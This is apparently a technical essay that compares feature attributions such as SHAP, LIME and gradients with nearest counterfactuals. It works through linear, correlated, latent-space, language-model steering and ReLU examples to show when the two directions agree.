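To test the division, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features and a linear approval rule. They trained a neural network on 80% of the applicants, reached an accuracy of 0.86 on the rest, and evaluated the explanations for 100 of those. Raw SHAP values matched the signs or ranking of the true effects no better than random numbers did. The formula for a linear model leads us to expect the result for signs. If a feature's distribution is symmetric, half of the applicants are below its mean, and their contributions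 have the opposite sign to the weight.

After the division, the average rank correlation with the true effects rose from near 0 to about 0.6. The signs became much more accurate for the features related to the credit score, but less accurate for marital status and for having a cosigner. This is only an indirect test of whether the division recovers a model's weights, because the researchers compared the results with the effects in the simulated data, and the network may have learned different ones.

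They also ran 100 simulations with independent, normally distributed features and linear boundaries. With more than 20 features, SHAP generally got fewer than half of the signs right. LIME did only slightly better, even though they had turned off its binning. The linear formula cannot explain LIME's poor result, so the trained networks or LIME's settings must have contributed.

### The question that contributions answer

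The contributions in these examples are correct. They explain why an applicant's score differs from a typical one, but they don't give the shortest path to another decision. Ragodos and colleagues call what SHAP estimates "situational importance", meaning the effect of a feature having a value other than its mean.

One of their simulated applicants, John, shows the difference. The model approved his loan, and his number of delinquent payments had the largest positive SHAP value. In the simulated rule, more delinquent payments make approval less likely. If we reverse the sign of the SHAP value to find a change that would lead to a refusal, we conclude that John should have fewer delinquent payments, which is wrong and also impossible because he has none. But applicants in this dataset average 12 delinquent payments, so his clean record is a good explanation of why he did better than most.

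Weights cannot give this kind of explanation. The two refused applicants at (5, 3) and (1, 7) have the same weights and the same counterfactual direction. With the average at (2, 2), however, their contributions are (6, 1) and (-2, 5), which show that the lender refused the first mainly for her high x1 and the second entirely for her high x2. If only the normal is faithful, as Wang and colleagues hold, we would have to give both applicants the same explanation. That makes sense if we want to describe the classifier, but much less if we want to know what is unusual about an applicant.

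Albini and colleagues describe the choice of background as a choice of contrastive question, which asks why an applicant's result differs from a particular group's. They accept that using the training set as the background can inform a model's developers, but object that an applicant who doesn't know what the other applicants are like cannot interpret the answer. Sarpong and Commey similarly think the question of which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, and want researchers to report the background with the result.

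This is a good defence of SHAP, but it does not support the claim that SHAP's output is the negative of the counterfactual direction. If contributions are meant to answer a different question, we have no reason to expect the two vectors to be parallel, and for a linear model we know exactly how rarely they are parallel.

### Which reading users need

The mathematics cannot determine which question a user has. Law and practice give some indications, but these conflict. According to Albini and colleagues, US credit regulations require lenders to explain an automatic refusal by giving the key factors that contributed to it. This wording fits contributions well, but a lender could also read it as requiring the factors whose change would reverse the decision.

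Many researchers read attributions as directions. Ragodos and colleagues examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from the explanations, while another 15% were worded ambiguously. Some papers took a positive SHAP value to mean that a feature promotes the outcome, and others advised policy makers to increase the features with high SHAP values. This is evidence that misreading is common in one field, but it does not show what a refused applicant or a model developer would want to know.

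The benchmark by Albini and colleagues cannot tell us either, because it assumes how applicants act on an explanation instead of observing them.

An experiment with people could test the readings separately. One group would see weights, a second contributions, and a third contributions together with the average applicant's values. Each participant would choose a change to get the applicant approved and name the feature that most distinguishes her from the average. The examples should resemble the one with the average at (4, 4), because the two readings give the same direction when the average is at (3, 1). If people in the third group still chose to raise x2, showing people the average applicant's values would not be enough to prevent the mistake.

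This would show how well each explanation serves each task, but not which task matters to users. To learn that, researchers would have to record what applicants and developers ask before they see any explanation, and what they do afterwards. If most rejected applicants ask how to get approved, and those given weights or counterfactuals later succeed with less effort, that would favour giving applicants a direction. If developers mostly ask why a particular case looks unusual, and they find more faults when shown contributions, contributions would suit them better.

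## How distance is measured, and in which space

So far, "nearest counterfactual" has nearly always meant the nearest by Euclidean distance. For the applicant at (5, 3), whose risk score 2x1 + x2 - 8 is 5, the shortest step to approval by that distance is (-2, -1). Other distances are common, and Wachter and colleagues recommend a weighted sum of absolute changes. The nearest counterfactual depends on which distance is used, but the gradient is (2, 1) regardless. The table compares three distances, assuming both features can take any value, including negative ones.

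| Distance | Shortest step | Length by that distance | Cosine with (-2, -1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (-2, -1) | 2.24 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute changes | (-2.5, 0) | 2.5 | 0.89 |
| Largest single change | (-1.67, -1.67) | 1.67 | 0.95 |

If length is the sum of the absolute changes, a unit decrease in either feature adds the same length, but a decrease in x1 lowers the score twice as much. The shortest change therefore alters only x1. If length is the largest absolute change, x2 can move as far as x1 without adding length, so both fall by 5/3.

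### The rule for any norm

We want the shortest step s that brings the score to zero, so w·s = -f(x). For a given way of measuring length, define the dual norm of w as the most that a step of length 1 can change the score:

||w||* = max of w·u over all u with ||u|| ≤ 1

A step of length L can lower the score by at most L||w||*, so no step shorter than f(x)/||w||* reaches the boundary. If u* is a step of length 1 that achieves the maximum, the shortest step is

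s = -(f(x) / ||w||*) u*

The three distances in the table belong to one family, ||s||_p = (Σ|s_i|^p)^(1/p), with p equal to 2, 1 and infinity. For p strictly between 1 and infinity, the dual norm has the same form with an exponent q such that 1/p + 1/q = 1, and the shortest step satisfies

s_i ∝ -sign(w_i) |w_i|^(q-1)

With p = 2, the power is 1 and the step is proportional to the weights. As p approaches 1, the power grows without limit and the change concentrates on the feature with the largest weight. As p grows, the power approaches zero and the changes become equal in size. With p = 3/2, the power is 2, so the loan applicant should move along (-4, -1). We got the same vector from CF-SHAP by attaching the trends to the contributions, and it is exact for this distance.

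All these distances preserve the signs of the gradient. Reversing the sign of one entry of a step does not change its length, so a step that raised x2 would do worse than an equally long step that lowered it. The distances preserve the gradient's proportions much less well, especially with many features. If a model has 100 weights drawn from a normal distribution, the cosine between the reversed gradient and the shortest step is typically about 0.8 when length is the largest change in any feature, and about 0.3 when it is the sum of the absolute changes.

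Some distances leave the direction undetermined. If distance is the sum of absolute changes and two features tie for the largest weight, the change can be divided between them in any proportion. A count of the changed features determines even less. On its own, it assigns the same distance to lowering x1 by 2.5, lowering x1 by 4, and lowering x2 by 5. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) report in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that Dandl and colleagues added such a count to their objective to favour sparse counterfactuals.

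### Units

Suppose the lender now records x1 in units ten times smaller. The applicant is then at (50, 3) and the score is 0.2x1 + x2 - 8, so every decision stays the same. The shortest Euclidean step to the boundary in the new units is about (-0.96, -4.81). Converted back, this step lowers the original x1 by less than 0.1 and x2 by 4.81, so nearly all of the change is now in the second feature.

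This happens because a weight is measured in points per unit of the feature, while a step is measured in units. Making the unit ten times smaller divides the weight by ten and multiplies the same step by ten. The gradient and the Euclidean step are still exactly opposite if we compute both in the new units. But if we find the counterfactual in the new units and convert it back to the old ones, the cosine between the step and the reversed old gradient is only 0.47.

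A SHAP contribution multiplies a weight by a difference in the feature, so the unit cancels. The average applicant at (2, 2) is now recorded as (20, 2), and the contributions are still 0.2 × 30 = 6 and 1 × 1 = 1. This is usually desirable, because an explanation should not depend on whether an amount is recorded in pounds or pence. But the counterfactual direction does change with the units, so the cosine between the contributions and the reversed step falls from 0.96 in the old units to 0.35 in the new ones. A match between SHAP values and a Euclidean counterfactual can therefore hold only in particular units, and researchers who report one should state how they scaled the features.

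The usual remedy is to divide each feature by how much it varies between people. Suppose x1 has a standard deviation of 1 and x2 one of 3. The shortest step then changes each feature in proportion to its weight times its variance, in the direction (-2, -9). If we use these standard deviations in the weighted sum that Wachter and colleagues recommend, the distance is 2.5 for lowering x1 alone and 5/3 for lowering x2 alone, so the nearest counterfactual changes only x2, the feature with the smaller weight.

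Standardising removes the dependence on units, but it makes the nearest counterfactual depend on the spread of applicants' features, though still not on their averages. The same person, refused by the same formula, can therefore have a different nearest counterfactual at a lender with different applicants.

### Correlated features

Dividing by the standard deviation treats every feature separately. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between features. It measures the length of a step s as √(sᵀΣ⁻¹s), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. A step is short by this measure if it changes the features in a combination that varies a lot between people.

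To find the shortest step to the boundary, minimise sᵀΣ⁻¹s subject to w·s = -f(x). At the minimum, Σ⁻¹s must be a multiple of w, so s is a multiple of Σw, and the constraint fixes its length:

s = -f(x) Σw / (wᵀΣw)

Suppose both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of -0.8, so applicants with a low x1 tend to have a high x2. Then Σw = (2 - 0.8, -1.6 + 1) = (1.2, -0.6) and wᵀΣw = 1.8. The step is about (-3.33, +1.67), which takes the applicant to (1.67, 4.67). This step raises her x2, although a higher x2 increases her risk score.

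The second entry of Σw is 1 plus twice the correlation, so it is negative when the correlation is below -0.5. At exactly -0.5, the nearest counterfactual does not change x2. At +0.8, the nearest counterfactual lowers x1 and x2 by nearly equal amounts, 1.71 and 1.59.

The step for -0.8 is poor advice for someone who can change each feature separately. Lowering x1 by 2.5 would be enough by itself, but the step lowers it by 3.33 to make up for the rise in x2. The step makes more sense for finding a similar applicant whom the lender would accept, because a much lower x1 with the same x2 is unusual in this population. The Mahalanobis length is 4.17 for lowering x1 alone, 3.73 for the step that raises x2, and 4.77 for the Euclidean step (-2, -1).

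The limit on how far correlation can turn the direction depends on κ, the largest variance of the data in any direction divided by the smallest. By a version of Kantorovich's inequality, the cosine between -w and -Σw is at least 2√κ/(1 + κ). In the loan example, the variances along the two diagonals are 1.8 and 0.2, so κ is 9 and the bound is 0.6, which is exactly the cosine for this applicant's step. With κ = 100, the bound is only about 0.2.

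Reversing SHAP's contributions with the average applicant at (4, 4) also gave (-2, 1), so by this distance the reversed contributions point along the shortest path. This agreement is a coincidence, because the contributions change with the applicant's distance from the average, while Σw is the same for every applicant. The agreement also disappears if SHAP uses conditional expectations to account for the correlation. For the same applicant and average, the contributions then become (0.8, 0.2), and reversing them lowers both features.

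Whenever moving against an attribution lowers a linear score, we can construct a covariance matrix Σ for which that attribution is a positive multiple of Σw. Claiming that an attribution is the reverse of the counterfactual direction "under some distance" therefore adds hardly anything to the claim that moving against it lowers the score. To test whether an attribution is the reverse of the counterfactual direction, we have to fix the distance before computing the attribution.

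### Weights and activation patterns

The difference between w and Σw also arises in neuroscience. Researchers train linear classifiers to tell from brain recordings what a person is doing, then use the weights to locate the relevant brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that this can be seriously misleading, and give the hypothetical example of a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut.

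Their simplest example has two measurement channels. The first records the signal of interest plus a strong distractor, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the distractor. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best classifier has weights (1, -1). The second channel gets a weight of the same magnitude as the first, although it contains none of the signal.

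Haufe and colleagues distinguish a backward model, which extracts a signal from the data, from a forward model, which describes how the signal appears in the data. The weights belong to the first. The second has an "activation pattern", whose entries show how strongly and with which sign the signal appears in each channel. They prove that every linear backward model has exactly one corresponding forward model, provided the remaining noise is uncorrelated with the extracted signal. For a single output, its pattern is

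a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

The shortest Mahalanobis step is therefore -f(x) a. This result comes from combining the two formulas; Haufe and colleagues do not discuss counterfactuals. The forward model splits a recording into a part proportional to the signal and a remainder. The nearest counterfactual changes the first part just enough to bring the score to zero and leaves the remainder unchanged.

A second example shows how far apart the two vectors can be. The two classes have means of (1.5, 0) and (-1.5, 0), so they differ only in the first channel. Within each class, the first channel has a variance of 1.02, the second has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is -0.30. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), with twice as much weight on the second channel, where the classes do not differ. It uses the second channel to cancel noise in the first, which raises the correlation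 with the class from 0.83 for the first channel alone to 0.92 for the classifier's output. The activation pattern is proportional to (1, 0).

For a recording at the first class's mean, (1.5, 0), the Euclidean step to the boundary is (-0.3, -0.6), which mostly changes the uninformative channel. The covariance-weighted step is (-1.5, 0), which ends halfway between the two classes. The Euclidean step is less than half as long in raw units, but longer when measured by the within-class covariance (2.8 compared with 2.3).

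The weights w and the pattern Σw are proportional only if w is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix Σ, a direction that Σ stretches without turning. Haufe and colleagues say instead that the channels must be uncorrelated. But uncorrelated channels with different variances can give a Σw that points in a different direction from w, and two correlated channels with equal variances and equal weights give a Σw parallel to w.

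The weights correctly predict how much this classifier's output would change if someone altered only the second channel, which someone auditing the classifier for weaknesses needs to know. A neuroscientist who wants to know where the activity is, or what a recording from the other class would look like, needs the pattern. The gradient points opposite to the Euclidean counterfactual and the pattern points opposite to the Mahalanobis one, so choosing a distance largely means choosing between these two purposes.

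### Features that cannot change

An applicant cannot change her date of birth, whatever its weight. If some features are fixed, the only permitted steps are those with zeros in those places, and the shortest Euclidean step is

s = -f(x) w_F / ||w_F||²

where w_F is the weight vector with the entries of the fixed features set to zero. If the loan applicant cannot change x2, her only route is to lower x1 by 2.5, and the cosine between this step and the full reversed gradient is 0.89. If she cannot change x1, she has to lower x2 by 5, and the cosine is 0.45. If the model gives no weight to the features she can change, no counterfactual exists for her, although the gradient is as large as ever.

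Under Euclidean distance, holding some features fixed does little harm to the claim, since we can delete those features from the gradient and reverse what is left. Under Mahalanobis distance, deleting them is not enough, because the step for the remaining features is proportional to their weights multiplied by their conditional covariance, which describes how they vary among people who share the same fixed values. This holds exactly for normally distributed features. For example, two features that are strongly correlated in the population only because both depend on age may be hardly correlated among people of the same age.

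A one-way limit matters only if the shortest step would violate it. Suppose x2 can only rise. The shortest Euclidean step lowers x2, so the best she can do is leave x2 alone and lower x1 by 2.5. With a correlation of -0.8 and the Mahalanobis distance, the shortest step already raises x2, so the limit has no effect. A floor can also matter, as in the example with smaller units, where the shortest step took x2 to -1.81. If x2 cannot be negative, she lowers it by 3, to zero, and also has to lower x1 by 1 in its original units.

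### Steps in a latent space

Measuring distance in pixels is also a problem for images, because tiny changes to thousands of pixels can alter a network's prediction without changing anything a person would notice. Many researchers therefore search for counterfactuals in the latent space of a generative model, where a short list of numbers z represents an image and a generator G turns z back into pixels, x = G(z).

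Let J be the generator's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each pixel with respect to each latent number. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score with respect to z is Jᵀ∇f. To first order, the shortest latent change that lowers the score points along -Jᵀ∇f. The generator turns a small latent change δ into a change of Jδ in the image, so in pixels the direction is

-JJᵀ∇f

The matrix JJᵀ replaces Σ. If the generator is linear and its latent variables are independent with variance 1, JJᵀ is exactly the covariance of the inputs it generates, so the latent counterfactual is the same as the Mahalanobis one. For the loan applicants with a correlation of -0.8, one such generator has a J with rows (1, 0) and (-0.8, 0.6). Its shortest latent step lowers x1 by 3.33 and raises x2 by 1.67.

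An attribution computed for the latent numbers is still the exact reverse of the first-order direction. But users want an attribution over pixels, and the pixel gradient matches only if it is an eigenvector of JJᵀ. The latent direction cannot raise the score, since its dot product with ∇f is minus the squared length of Jᵀ∇f, but it can be arbitrarily close to perpendicular to ∇f. An image has far more pixels than latent numbers, so JJᵀ removes most directions. With a single latent number, the generator fixes the line along which the image can move, and the gradient determines only which way it moves.

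Goldwasser and Hooker use this kind of search in a method they call Counterfactual Attacks. It encodes an image as z and repeatedly takes a gradient step in the latent space,

z ← z + η ∇_z f(G(z))

until the score reaches a target, with a minus sign if the score has to fall. Starting with a handwritten 6 that a network had taken for a 0, the search gradually lengthened the stroke at the top left until the network recognised a 6. For photographs of celebrities, they trained the generator StyleGAN3 and changed the answers of classifiers that judged whether a face was smiling, young, attractive or male.

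The objective has no penalty on distance. The path starts in the locally steepest latent direction but can bend, so its endpoint need not be the nearest one. For the faces, the search also went past the boundary, to a probability of 0.25 or 0.75. The experiments used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each latent number separately. Its first step changes every number by about the same amount. That is the shortest direction when distance is measured by the largest change in any single number, so choosing an optimiser can amount to choosing a distance measure.

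Goldwasser and Hooker then derive an attribution from the counterfactual. Using labels such as "lipstick" or "eyeglasses", they fit a model g_a that predicts each attribute a, and define its importance as

φ_a = [g_a(x') - g_a(x)] / (range of the attribute)

These scores make the counterfactuals much easier to interpret. For example, when the search made a face look male to the classifier, the scores showed a loss of makeup, lipstick and wavy hair. But the scores match the counterfactual by construction, so they are not evidence that a separately computed attribution would match it too. Like the raw difference between an input and a counterfactual, they can also give weight to an attribute that the classifier does not use, if that attribute's latent direction overlaps with the direction of the search. In one example the counterfactual clearly had shorter hair, but the dataset has no label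 for hair length, and the closest label was wavy hair.

Another way to get recognisable changes is to stay in pixel space and replace the gradient. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) treat a network as a linear operator W(x) that depends on the input, and map a class u back to the pixels as W(x)ᵀu, without differentiating W. For ReLU and max-pooling layers this "pullback" equals the gradient, so they also soften these layers' on-off decisions in the backward pass. Replacing gradients with pullbacks improved attribution quality scores in 46 of 60 comparisons. Following the pullback for ten steps gave random photographs the neck, eyes and beak of an ostrich, while following the gradient produced mostly noise.

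Satkiewicz and colleagues interpret such a displacement as a counterfactual perturbation. Following the attribution changes the image in a meaningful way, but they compare the perturbations only by eye, and their method takes a fixed number of steps instead of stopping at the decision boundary. Where the gradient differs from the softened pullback, the gradient is still the direction of steepest change in Euclidean distance. The ostrich examples suggest that people do not want the counterfactual that is nearest in pixel space, but it is unclear what distance they have in mind.

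### Distances between embeddings

Many current systems use a large pretrained encoder to turn an input into a vector, called an embedding, and a small linear classifier, or head, to classify it. The classifier is exactly linear in the embedding space, so for two classes the projection formula gives the nearest point where the prediction changes. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) examined how far away such points are.

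One study froze eight encoders for images, text or both, trained linear heads on five datasets, and ran the same gradient search from each embedding within a fixed radius. Models with nearly equal accuracy differed widely in how often the search changed the prediction. On handwritten digits, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer differed by 0.01 in accuracy but by 65 percentage points in how often predictions changed. On film reviews, BERT and RoBERTa had the same accuracy to two decimal places but differed by 19 points.

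All the encoders for a dataset had the same search radius. If we multiply an encoder's embeddings by ten and divide the weights of its head by ten, every prediction stays the same, but every boundary is ten times further away. Unless the embeddings are on a common scale, part of the gap between two encoders may be a difference in units.

A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the embeddings and retraining only the head. The search's success rate still varied substantially between random starting points, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. Stronger regularisation moved the boundary further from the data on average, and the search then succeeded less often. Since the heads had different weights on the same embeddings, this is good evidence that accuracy does not determine the nearest counterfactual. The reported distances and success rates do not show how much the directions changed.

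Gemou and colleagues also argue that changing a prediction is useful only if the resulting point lies near real examples of the new class. They measure this "local support" by the distance to the 20th nearest example. Distance to the boundary predicted the success of the search much better than accuracy did, and adding local support improved the prediction further. The first result follows almost directly from the setup, since with a linear head the search can succeed only if the boundary lies within its radius. The second is harder to interpret because the search in the main experiments uses only the classifier, not the data, so local support cannot cause it to succeed. Local support may be a proxy for some other property of the starting point.

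In a case study they did add support to the objective, as a penalty on the distance to nearby examples of the target class. A search that had failed to turn an 8 into a 3 then succeeded, and its final distance from the target examples fell from 11.32 to 6.06. The new search also used a rescaled step size and radius, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. Such a penalty pulls the search away from the direction of the weights and toward the data, for much the same reason as the Mahalanobis distance does.

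### Reading a concept and changing it in a language model

Research on language models uses a similar pair of directions, one for probing and one for steering. A probe is a linear classifier that detects a concept, such as whether a text is in French, from the model's internal vectors. Steering adds a vector to the internal state so that the model expresses the concept. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) worked out when the probe's weights are also the right vector for steering.

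A language model turns a context into a vector λ, and each possible next word has a vector γ. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ·γ). A concept such as male to female has a reading direction γ_W if differences like "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" all point the same way. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then a positive multiple of λ·γ_W. So γ_W serves as the weights, and adding it to λ changes the concept over the shortest Euclidean distance.

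Adding a concept's reading direction to λ can also change other concepts. Suppose that in two dimensions the reading direction for gender is (1, 0) and the one for language is (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to λ raises the log-odds for gender by 1 and those for language by 0.6. Adding (0.8, -0.6) raises the log-odds for gender by 0.8 and doesn't change those for language. Park and colleagues define a concept's changing direction as one that affects that concept and no other that can vary independently of it.

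They connect the two directions through what they call a causal inner product, under which the reading directions of independent concepts are perpendicular. They estimate it from the model's vocabulary, and the changing direction becomes

λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_W

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors, with every word counted equally. This has the same form as the covariance-weighted counterfactual, and we can work out which distance it belongs to. It is the shortest step s if length is √(sᵀCov(γ)s). Since s·γ is the change in a word's logit, meaning its score before the model converts scores to probabilities, this length is the standard deviation of the changes across the vocabulary. The changing direction therefore reaches a given change in the concept with the least variation in all the words' scores.

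Training does not determine which distance is right. Multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix A and all the context vectors by the inverse of its transpose leaves every probability the same but can change Euclidean lengths and angles. Recording the loan feature in smaller units was a simple case of this. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore describes the hypothesis that concepts are directions as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

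Park and colleagues tested their account on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and 27 concepts. The word pairs for each concept lined up with a common direction, except for the concept thing to part. Adding the direction that changes gender raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" but left the log-odds of "King" against "king" roughly unchanged. After "Long live the", adding enough of this direction made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

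Park and colleagues also found that most reading directions were nearly perpendicular under their inner product, but this is weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the same perpendicularity occurs practically everywhere, even where it should not. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular too. The steering results are less vulnerable to this objection because they measure what the model does. The theory also leaves one free number per dimension in the formula, and Park and colleagues set all of them to 1 without a principle for doing so.

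Three years later, members of the same group explicitly posed steering as a nearest-counterfactual problem. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) look for the closest λ at which a probe gives a chosen score. With Euclidean distance, the answer is to add the probe's weights β. They object that β is an operator on the space of λ, not a member of it, which is the same mismatch as between points per unit and units. They instead use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities change. They prove that the closest point is then the one where the probability-weighted average word vector has moved along β.

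Suppose the vocabulary has three words, "father", "mother" and "friend", with vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). At λ = (-2, 0), their probabilities are 47%, 6% and 47%. The log-odds of "mother" against "father" are the first entry of λ, and we want to raise them from -2 to 2. The nearest such point by Euclidean distance is (2, 0), which gives 11%, 79% and 11%, so "friend" loses most of its probability even though the goal concerns only the other two words. The nearest by the other distance is (2, 2), which gives 6%, 47% and 47%. This swaps the probabilities of "father" and "mother" and leaves that of "friend" unchanged.

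For a small step, the rule is

Δλ ∝ Cov[γ | λ]⁻¹ β

This is the 2023 formula, except that the covariance now weights each word by its current probability. The two formulas agree when all words are equally likely. Otherwise, the direction depends on λ, so no single steering vector can be the shortest route from every context. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that control robots, where the steering direction generally depends on the current state.

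In tests on the language model Gemma-3-4B and the image-text model MetaCLIP-2, both methods changed the target concept, but the Euclidean method disturbed unrelated outputs more. For instance, when Park and colleagues steered from cat to dog, the Euclidean method ranked a picture containing both animals first partway through. Park and colleagues' own method minimises the same kind of divergence that one of their measures of disturbance uses, so we would expect it to do better on that measure. It also did better on the ranking of unrelated outputs, which it does not directly optimise.

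The Euclidean method sometimes preserved unrelated probabilities well, usually when the probe was the difference between average context vectors. When the model is very confident, only a few words have any probability and the covariance matrix has no usable inverse, so Park and colleagues must add a multiple of the identity matrix to it. The larger that multiple, the closer the step comes to β. The theorem also assumes that the probe reads the concept equally well everywhere on its hyperplane, which they call a stringent requirement. The experiments cover only the model's final layer, while practitioners often steer earlier ones.

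## Curved and piecewise-linear boundaries

The gradient of a linear score points the same way everywhere, but for most other scores it changes direction from point to point. The shortest Euclidean step from an input to a smooth boundary points opposite to the gradient at the step's endpoint, provided that gradient is nonzero. A saliency map uses the gradient at the input, so the reverse of that gradient points toward the nearest counterfactual only if the gradient has the same direction at both ends of the step.

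### Scores with parallel contours

The gradient at an input is perpendicular to the contour through that input (the set of inputs with the same score). The contours of a linear score are parallel hyperplanes, and the decision boundary is one of them. Applying a strictly increasing function h to a linear score changes the values on the contours without moving them. The new gradient is h′(w·x + b) w, which still points along w wherever h′ is not zero. In logistic regression, for example, the gradient of the probability is about 250 times shorter at a probability of 0.999 than at 0.5, but it has the same direction.

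The contours are also parallel if the score equals the distance to the boundary, with a minus sign for inputs on the other side. Moving directly away from the nearest boundary point raises this "signed distance" by one unit per unit of distance, and no direction raises it faster. The gradient therefore has length 1, and the nearest counterfactual is

x' = x - f(x) ∇f(x)

*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that every binary classifier has a score like this if each of its two classes is a closed set. So we cannot tell from a model's decisions alone whether its gradients point away from the nearest counterfactuals. We could replace the model's score with the signed distance to the boundary without changing any decision, and the gradient would then point exactly away from the nearest counterfactual, except at inputs where two boundary points are equally near and the gradient does not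 exist.

### An elliptical boundary

Consider the score

f = 1 - x1²/4 - x2²

which is positive inside an ellipse that extends 2 units from its centre along the first axis and 1 unit along the second. At (0.4, 0) the gradient is (-0.2, 0). Its reverse points along the first axis to the boundary point (2, 0), which is 1.6 away.

Substituting x2² = 1 - x1²/4 into the squared distance (x1 - 0.4)² + x2² gives 0.75x1² - 0.8x1 + 1.16, which is smallest at x1 = 0.53. The nearest boundary points are therefore about (0.53, 0.96) and (0.53, -0.96), both 0.97 away. The step to either point has a cosine similarity of only 0.14 with the reversed gradient, an angle of about 82 degrees.

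The reversed gradient can differ in direction from the step to the nearest boundary point even without a tie between two such points. At (0.4, 0.1), the nearest boundary point is unique, at about (0.52, 0.97), and the reversed gradient is 37 degrees away from the step to it. The gradient describes only how fast the score falls at the start of a step. Near the first axis, the score hardly changes with x2 at first, but it falls increasingly fast as x2 grows.

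Close to the boundary, the reversed gradient and the shortest step agree again. At a point 0.1 inside the ellipse from (0.53, 0.96), they are within one degree of each other. How close the input must be depends on the curvature. On the first axis, the reversed gradient is exactly right from x1 = 1.5 to the boundary at x1 = 2, because the ellipse has a radius of curvature of 0.5 at that boundary point. Inputs further inside on the axis are closer to boundary points above and below it.

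### Linear pieces

Each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off, and inputs with the same pattern of active units form a polytope, a region with flat sides. The network is exactly linear within each region, so its boundary is made of flat segments and its gradient jumps between regions. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) describe transformers as approximately piecewise linear too.

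Suppose the lender now gives applicants an extra reduction in risk when x2 is below 2.5:

f = 2x1 + x2 - 8 - 4 ReLU(2.5 - x2)

The new score equals the old one when x2 is at least 2.5, and equals 2x1 + 5x2 - 18 when x2 is lower. The applicant at (5, 3) still scores 5, and her gradient is still (2, 1). Her nearest counterfactual under the old score was (3, 2), but the new score there is -2, so the boundary no longer passes through that point. Her nearest counterfactual is now about (4.52, 1.79), which is 1.30 away in the direction (-2, -5). The cosine between her gradient and the normal at that point is 0.75. If she follows the reversed gradient, she has to move 1.74 to reach the boundary.

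Wang and colleagues describe this failure for ReLU networks in general. When the nearest segment of the boundary lies outside the input's region, the gradient can be normal to the extension of some other segment, where the network has no such boundary. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, distinguish two cases. If a boundary crosses the input's region, the gradient is perpendicular to it, and otherwise the gradient is perpendicular only to an extension. Even the first case does not guarantee that the gradient points toward the nearest counterfactual. A real segment crosses the applicant's region, but it is at least 2.3 away from her.

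We can see why by writing the new score as the smaller of two linear scores, 2x1 + x2 - 8 and 2x1 + 5x2 - 18. At (5, 3) these are 5 and 7, so the gradient is that of the first score. The distance to the line where each score is zero is the score divided by the length of its weights, which gives 5/√5 = 2.24 and 7/√29 = 1.30. The nearest boundary is therefore on the second line, although the gradient comes from the first.

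Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, show that a gradient step lands exactly on the boundary if the segment from the input to the predicted boundary point stays in one linear region. They also prove that this point is the closest boundary point for the local linear model, but it may not be the closest for the network. From (3.5, 3), for example, the gradient step stays in one region and reaches the boundary at (2.7, 2.6), 0.89 away, but the boundary point (3.22, 2.31) is only 0.74 away. The step is guaranteed to reach the nearest counterfactual if the whole ball around the input with radius f(x)/||∇f(x)|| lies in one region, because then the score cannot reach zero anywhere closer.

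### How fast the gradient turns

Wang and colleagues also bound the difference between the gradient at the input, g(x), and the gradient n at the nearest boundary point x'. Suppose that for every point z within a distance δ of the input

||g(z) - g(x)|| ≤ λ ||z - x||

and that x' is within this distance as well. Their Proposition 1 then states that

||n - g(x)|| ≤ λ ||x - x'||

The proof is to substitute x' for z. Dividing the bound by ||n|| then limits the angle between the two gradients. If λ||x - x'||/||n|| is less than 1, the sine of that angle is at most this ratio.

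For the ellipse, λ is 2. At (0.4, 0) the bound is 2 × 0.97 = 1.95, which is also the length of n, so the ratio is 1 and the proposition allows angles up to 90 degrees. The actual angle is 82 degrees, so the bound is not overly loose. For the input 0.1 from the boundary, the proposition allows at most 6 degrees.

The condition is hard to satisfy for ReLU networks. For the applicant at (5, 3), the gradient changes by 4 at a kink 0.5 away, so λ has to be at least 8. The bound is then 10.4, about twice the length of n, which is too large to restrict the angle. For an applicant nearer the kink, λ is even larger. Sarpong and Commey summarise constructions by other researchers in which a tiny change to a typical input substantially alters a ReLU network's gradient attributions but barely changes its prediction.

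### Smoothing

One remedy is to average the gradient over noisy copies of the input. For the applicant at (5, 3), Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 puts x2 below 2.5 about 31% of the time. The average gradient is (2, 2.23), and its cosine with the normal (2, 5) is 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the gradient without noise.

This average is also the gradient of a smoothed model, whose score is the original score averaged over the same noise. Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers a one-layer ReLU network smoothed with noise of standard deviation σ. If the smoothed gradient keeps at least a fixed length between the input and the nearest adversarial example, the gradients at those two points differ by at most an amount roughly proportional to 1/σ.

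The theorem establishes less about direction than it seems to. Its proof covers a single unit, ReLU(w·x), whose gradient is a multiple of w everywhere, with or without smoothing, so the gradients can differ only in length. The proof also replaces the distance to the boundary with a certified radius. This radius is a lower bound on that distance, so an upper bound on the difference follows only if the certificate is tight.

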